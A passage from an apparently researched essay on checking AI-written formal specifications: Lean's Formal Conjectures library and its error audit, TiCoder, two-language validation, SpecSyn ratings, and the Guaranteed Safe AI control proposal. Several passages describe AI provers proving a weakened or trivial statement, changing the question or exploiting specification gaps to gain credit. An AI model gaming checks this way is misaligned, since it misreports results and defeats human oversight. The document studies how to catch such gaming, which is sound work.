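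Their result also concerns methods that must work on every polynomial, and it limits human translators just as much. It doesn't rule out an AI that translates the textbooks people actually write and declines the passages it can't settle.

In Lean's library, the function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. An AI that uses this function to define N in the example gets N = 0 and r = 1 even when no such N exists. Lean accepts the proof, since (1 + 1)² does equal 1 + 2 + 1, and gives no warning that the textbook's N doesn't exist. A reviewer can guard against this by asking for a proof that each defined object exists.

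## How people check specifications written by AI

Suppose an AI system writes 200 specifications and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer reads them all, catches ten of the wrong ones, and approves the other ten. If she also approves all 180 correct ones, about 5% of the specifications she approves are wrong. At 15 minutes per specification, the review takes her 50 hours.

The AI could easily write ten times as many. At the same rates, 2,000 specifications would take 500 hours to read, and she would approve 100 wrong ones. If she still has only 50 hours, she can read 200 and leave 1,800 unread, or spend a minute and a half on each of the 2,000 and probably catch fewer errors.

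A tool that removes ten of the 20 errors before she starts may or may not help, depending on which ten it removes:

| What the tool removes first | Errors left for the reviewer | Errors she approves |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 20 | 10 |
| ten errors at random | 10 | 5 on average |
| the ten she would have caught | 10 | 10 |

These numbers are invented, but any method for checking AI-written specifications faces the same difficulty. As Lahiri argues, only the user can judge whether a specification is right, so no tool can do all the checking.

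### A library of unsolved problems

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how people review such specifications. It describes a public library of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, which Google DeepMind maintains with many outside contributors. Of these, 1,642 are open problems, 2,923 are solved problems, and the rest are supporting statements. Nearly half of the library comes from problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. AI developers use the library to test their systems, so if a statement is wrong, an AI may solve a different problem from the one intended.

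Contributors wrote the first statements by hand, but now write most new ones with AI tools. The maintainers check them in several ways:

- A person who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every contribution. Reviewers also use language models to compare the formal statement with its source.
- Contributors are expected to supply small test statements, with proofs, for each new definition. A definition of "prime", for example, might come with proofs that 7 is prime and 1 is not. Tests and similar statements make up 36% of the library.
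- AI provers regularly try to prove or disprove the statements, and people inspect whatever they achieve.
- Mathematicians outside the project report errors they notice.

AI provers help check formal statements of open problems because the problems themselves are hard. If a prover quickly settles a statement, that statement may be easier than the problem it was meant to express. The maintainers report that these successes mostly reveal wrong statements. The method is less likely to catch a wrong statement that is as hard to settle as the right one.

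The maintainers call a wrong statement a *misformalisation* and distinguish three levels. At the translation level, the informal text is clear and correct but the Lean version doesn't match it. At the underspecified level, the informal text is correct but leaves something unsaid. At the source level, the informal text itself isn't what its author meant. They have fixed 291 cases:

| Level | Type of error | Cases | Share |
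|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | misrepresentation, such as a wrong quantifier or a missing condition | 140 | 48% |
| Translation | semantic, a misunderstanding of how Lean represents something | 103 | 35% |
| Translation | syntactic, such as a misplaced bracket | 9 | 3% |
| Underspecified | an unstated convention | 23 | 8% |
| Source | reporting, where the statement changed as people repeated it | 15 | 5% |
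| Source | a mathematical error | 1 | 0.3% |

One semantic error was in a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean gives every polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficient is 0 for powers above the highest one that occurs, such as x³ in x² + x + 1. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition. The corrected definition requires only the coefficients up to the highest power to be odd.

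The single mathematical error was in the published form of Erdős problem 728. The problem asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. Both a and b must be larger than some small fraction of n, and a + b must exceed n by more than a constant times log n. Taking a = b = n meets the size conditions when n is large, and it meets the divisibility condition because both products equal n! × n!. The published problem had left out an upper limit on a + b that would rule out this trivial answer.

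### Problems 978 and 124

Writing a formal statement can also improve the original problem. Erdős problem 978 asked whether a polynomial f of degree k has "(k − 2)-power-free" values f(n) for infinitely many n, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides f(n). Several attempts to formalise the question showed that it needed extra conditions.

For example, f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8 has degree 5, so the question is whether f(n) is free of cubes for infinitely many n. But 120 divides any product of five consecutive integers, so 8 divides every value of f. Since 8 is 2³, no value is free of cubes, and the answer is "no" for a reason that has little to do with what Erdős was asking. The revised problem rules out such cases by requiring that, for every prime p, there is some n for which p to the power k − 2 does not divide f(n). It also requires k to be greater than 3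 and not a power of two.

The formal statement of problem 124 had the opposite fault, an unintended condition. Like an extra precondition, it made the theorem weaker. Boris Alexeev proved the statement with Aristotle, an AI prover, but the proof did not use the condition, so anyone could delete the condition and keep the proof. If the proof had relied on it, Alexeev would have solved only part of the problem.

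### How many errors remained

The 291 fixes cover only the errors people found, so they don't measure how many there were. The best evidence on the total comes from an audit of 100 statements already in the library, drawn at random from those that weren't open problems. At least 14 did not match their source. Seven of these differed slightly in meaning but were at least as hard to prove as the originals, four were impossible to prove as written, and three claimed less than the source.

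An error rate of at least 14% is high for a library with expert reviewers, although with only 100 statements checked, the true rate could easily be 9% or 20%. It is also much higher than the rate of recorded fixes, since the 291 fixes amount to only 4% of the present library. The two figures cover different statements and dates, but a deliberate audit seems to find errors that routine review misses. The three statements that were too weak are the most worrying, because an AI could prove one of them and get credit for the full result.

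People can put more work into a statement that many others will use. For example, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used the library's statement of the problem with only technical changes, so OpenAI did not have to write its own definition of success.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) built a test of 68 conjectures. They took 50 statements from the library, and an AI system wrote the other 18. Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, then compared each of the 18 with the original problem. To stop an AI from changing the question, they use a checker that accepts a proof only if its statement and all the definitions behind it are identical to those in their own copy.

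That checker can't determine whether the statement was the right one. *Formal Conjectures* credits an earlier AI system with resolving nine Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine were formal *statements* belonging to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. Problem 741, for instance, concerns the density of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of the numbers up to N that are in the set, as N grows. For some sets this share never settles, so mathematicians also use an upper density, the highest level to which the share keeps returning, and a lower density, the lowest such level. Lean can't determine which of the three Erdős meant. The AI disproved the claim for density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density is still open.

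Problems that ask for a number have another weakness. Dividing natural numbers in Lean drops the remainder, so 1/2 is 0. If a statement asks for the value of 1/2 × 2 without fixing the kind of number, an AI can answer with the natural number 0 or the rational number 1, and Lean will accept either. Contributors therefore fix the kind of number in advance. Even then, an AI asked for the smallest n with some property could define its answer as "the smallest n with that property", which might be provable but would give a mathematician no new information.

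### Asking users about one test at a time

Most users can't review a Lean statement, but they can often judge an example. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, explain how TiCoder, the tool that shows users generated tests, decides which test to show first. It runs every test on every candidate program and divides the smaller of the two groups, passes or failures, by the larger. With ten candidate programs, three tests might score like this:

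| Test | Programs that pass | Programs that fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 1 |

TiCoder would ask about test C, because either answer eliminates five programs. If it asked about test B and the user approved it, nine programs would remain.

In one example, a user requests a program that checks whether a string contains "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". TiCoder might prompt the user to decide whether "aa_bb_cc" should pass. A user who wants exactly two sequences says no, which removes every program that allows three. In another version of the tool, users who reject a test can also supply the correct output. This takes more effort but relies less on the language model.

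Fakhoury and colleagues tested both versions of TiCoder with 15 programmers, using an ordinary coding assistant for comparison. Lahiri reports that participants judged the AI's code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% with it. They also found the work less demanding with TiCoder. Unlike most studies of this kind, this one measured whether people reached the right verdict.

The result is mostly of historical interest, because the paper dates from April 2024 and the models in it, such as text-davinci-003 and GPT-4-32k, are obsolete. Current models make different mistakes, so the gain could be larger or smaller today. But a request can be ambiguous however good the model is, so a question about "aa_bb_cc" would be just as useful now.

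Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a larger test without people, in which a correct program answered TiCoder's questions. The share of problems for which TiCoder's first suggested program was correct rose by about 46 percentage points within five questions. This is the gain for a user who never makes a mistake. A real user who wrongly rejects a test may eliminate all the correct programs. The method also becomes impractical when a test is too complicated for the user to judge.

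### Accepting only what two languages agree on

A company might prefer to involve people only when the AI is unsure. To gauge how sure it is, the company could have a model write many specifications for the same request and accept the most common one, but the model may make the same mistake in many of them.

Voting, which picks the version a model writes most often, can choose a wrong specification. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The task is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is no such position. For [6,0,1,2,3] the answer is 1, counting from 0. Of 30 specifications written by the model Qwen3.6-Flash, only five were correct, while eight were equivalent to one another and wrong because they allowed −1 for every list.

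Their own method has four steps:

1. The model writes ten specifications in a standard logical notation.
2. A program cuts these into fragments and builds two small languages from them. Both languages can express all ten specifications, but each specification has a different structure in the two languages.
3. The model writes ten new specifications in each language.
4. A solver compares them, and the tool accepts a specification only if the solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

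For example, one language might build "if p then q" from two pieces, "if p then …" and "q", while the other might need three, "if … then …", "p" and "q". The model can't turn one version into the other by renaming the pieces, so it has to work out the formula again. Dai and colleagues hope this makes the model less likely to repeat a mistake.

They tested the method on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and on harder problems from LiveCodeBench. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected wrong outputs from every faulty program. They compared the method with voting and with a *round trip*, in which the model translates its specification into English and back, and the tool accepts it if the result is equivalent. The table gives the percentage of accepted specifications that were correct:

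| Problems and model | Voting | Round trip | Two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-5.4 mini | 36 | 24 | 44 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen without extended reasoning | 59 | 54 | 68 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen with extended reasoning | 63 | 71 | 69 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 26 | 11 | 50 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen without extended reasoning | 44 | 33 | 56 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen with extended reasoning | 58 | 41 | 64 |

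The two-language method came first in five of the six rows, but 31% to 56% of the specifications it accepted did not meet the standard. Some of these may be correct, because the solver sometimes ran out of time, but others may have passed only because the tests were incomplete. All three setups used small, cheap models, so a stronger model might do better.

The method accepts far fewer specifications than voting does. It accepted at least one for 30% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 73% and 49% for voting. Multiplying these shares by the average accuracy per task gives a rough picture of what would happen with 100 HumanEval+ tasks if a team used one accepted specification for each:

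| Method | Correct specification | Wrong specification | None, so a person must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 24 | 49 | 27 |
| Two languages | 15 | 15 | 70 |

Voting gives the team more correct specifications but also more than three times as many wrong ones. The second row is better for a team that needs to avoid wrong specifications, but people then have to do 70 tasks themselves, and half of the accepted specifications are still wrong.

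### Shared mistakes and ambiguous requests

Dai and colleagues also checked whether their method makes errors less alike. When two specifications in the standard notation were both wrong, they were equivalent 25% of the time on HumanEval+ and 10% on LiveCodeBench. For wrong specifications from the two special languages, the rates were 22% and 6%. Knight and Leveson had found that programs written by different people can share errors. The method makes such shared errors less common, though the improvement on HumanEval+ is small.

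Dai and colleagues found that in most cases where the tool accepted a wrong specification, none of the first ten specifications, from which both languages were built, had been right. The different structures seem to matter. When the researchers split the first specifications into two groups and built a language from each, without requiring different structures, the share of accepted specifications that were correct fell by 15% in relative terms.

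Disagreement between the languages can also reveal that a request is ambiguous. One HumanEval task gives two words and asks whether the second, or any *rotation* of it, occurs in the first. (Rotating "abc" gives "bca" and "cab".) The task doesn't specify the answer when the second word is empty. Of the 22 valid specifications in the standard notation, the largest group, of 13, required "true" in that case, and a group of only two required "false". In one of the special languages, eight out of ten required "false", while in the other all ten required "true".

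Voting would have hidden this question, but a tool that compares the languages could show it to the user as a single example. However, Dai and colleagues found the case by inspecting results by hand, and they have not tested how often disagreement indicates real ambiguity.

### Why ratings don't measure error detection

Some researchers ask people to rate AI-written specifications instead. For *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 17 computer science students trained in ACSL, a notation for specifying C programs. The students saw 14 functions, each with five specifications. Four came from AI tools, including the researchers' own, SpecSyn, and the fifth was a reference that three doctoral students had written and cross-checked. The students rated from 1 to 5 how well each specification captured what the function was intended to do, without knowing which source it came from.

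Ma and colleagues had separately measured how much of the reference each tool's specifications covered, on a larger set of 50 programs:

| Source | Average rating | Best average coverage of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3.95 | 100% by definition |
| SpecSyn | 4.07 | 76% |
| SpecGen | 3.92 | 60% |
| Preguss | 2.93 | 31% |
| AutoSpec | 1.62 | 22% |

The students could recognise a very weak specification, but they gave nearly the same rating to the reference, to SpecSyn, which covered about three quarters of it, and to a tool that covered only 60%. The differences among these three were not statistically significant. The coverage figures come from more functions than the students saw, so some of the missing requirements may be in functions they did not see. Still, a team could not tell from the ratings that SpecSyn tends to leave out a quarter of the reference.

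A rating combines many impressions, so a student may give 4 out of 5 to a specification whose statements are all true and easy to follow without noticing that a necessary one is missing. The specifications also had no planted errors, so there was no list of mistakes for the students to find or miss. To measure detection, the researchers could have removed one requirement from half of the references and asked which specifications were incomplete. Given people's bias towards approval, the result might have been much worse than 4 out of 5.

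The references may also have copied bugs, because the doctoral students drafted most of them from the code itself.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The stakes are much higher in a proposal to control powerful AI systems with formal specifications. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three components:

- A *safety specification* describes which outcomes are acceptable.
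- A *world model* describes how the AI's surroundings behave and how its actions affect them.
- A *verifier* establishes that the AI meets the specification in that model, or that the probability of a violation stays below some limit.

The attraction is that people might be able to oversee an AI that they don't understand. They would audit the specification and the world model and leave the proof to a machine. This argument has four premises:

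1. People can write a specification that rules out the outcomes they fear.
2. The world model covers every effect of the AI that matters to the specification.
3. Somebody, perhaps the AI itself, can produce a proof about the AI's behaviour that a trusted program can check.
4. People can audit the specification and the world model reliably.

If all four are true, people can rely on the AI without knowing how it reaches its decisions.

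Checking the proof is the easiest part to trust, because a sound checker rejects an invalid proof no matter how clever or dishonest its author is. Producing the proof is much harder. The systems that people have fully verified, such as IronFleet, had short specifications, and their programmers wrote the code with a proof in mind. Neither is true of a large neural network. The guarantee might instead cover each of the AI's outputs, such as a program or a plan, which may be easier to verify than the network itself.

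Writing the specification raises the difficulties that Smith found with his refrigerator. "Nobody gets hurt" is easy to agree with, but a machine needs a definition of "hurt", and an author who thinks of burns and falls may forget slow poisoning. One reply is that a safety specification only has to describe what people can't accept, not everything they want. That makes it shorter, but it still permits any harm its author leaves out. Another reply is to use several specifications at once, which the proposal allows. If the AI has to meet all of them, poisoning is ruled out as long as one author remembers to include it.

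A powerful AI also makes omissions more dangerous. Suppose one in 1,000 of the plans a specification permits would cause serious harm. A system that picks a permitted plan at random will rarely pick a harmful one. But if a harmful plan is the cheapest, a system that searches for the cheapest plan will pick it every time.

The world model has to describe the surroundings correctly, which the Warsaw braking logic failed to do. Under the proposal, the level of detail depends on the specification and on where people use the AI, so the model need not be complete. Where feasible, it should *overapproximate*, meaning include more possible behaviour than really occurs. A cautious model of a landing would have allowed for either landing gear staying lightly loaded for many seconds, and engineers could not then have proved that the spoilers always open promptly.

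But designers can be cautious only about things they have thought of, and the designers at Thule hadn't considered the moon. Also, if a model overapproximates so much that it allows almost anything to happen, no useful plan will be provably safe.

A numerical guarantee doesn't remove this uncertainty. Let b be the proved limit on the probability of harm, and q the probability that the specification or the world model is wrong in a way that matters. In the worst case, harm always follows when they are wrong, so the total risk can be as high as:

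q + (1 − q) × b

If b is one in a million and q is one in a hundred, the total is about one in a hundred. Improving the proof until b is one in a billion would make almost no difference. Lowering the total substantially requires lowering q, which depends on how well people audit the two texts.

Reliable auditing is the premise with the least evidence. The audit of *Formal Conjectures* found at least 14 unfaithful statements in 100, although expert reviewers had already approved them. Those statements were in pure mathematics, which doesn't require modelling weather or human behaviour. A world model for an AI that runs a chemical plant would also be far longer than any of them.

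Defenders of the proposal can reasonably reply that auditors would not have to read thousands of unrelated specifications. Many AI systems could share one world model of a chemical plant, so hundreds of engineers could spend years on it, correct it whenever an instrument reading contradicts it, and deliberately insert errors to measure how many they catch. Almost no specification has had that much scrutiny. The approach would suit a chemical plant, which changes slowly and which engineers already model in detail. It would be harder to apply to a general assistant that writes software and talks to millions of people, because nobody has a model of everything those people might do with its answers.
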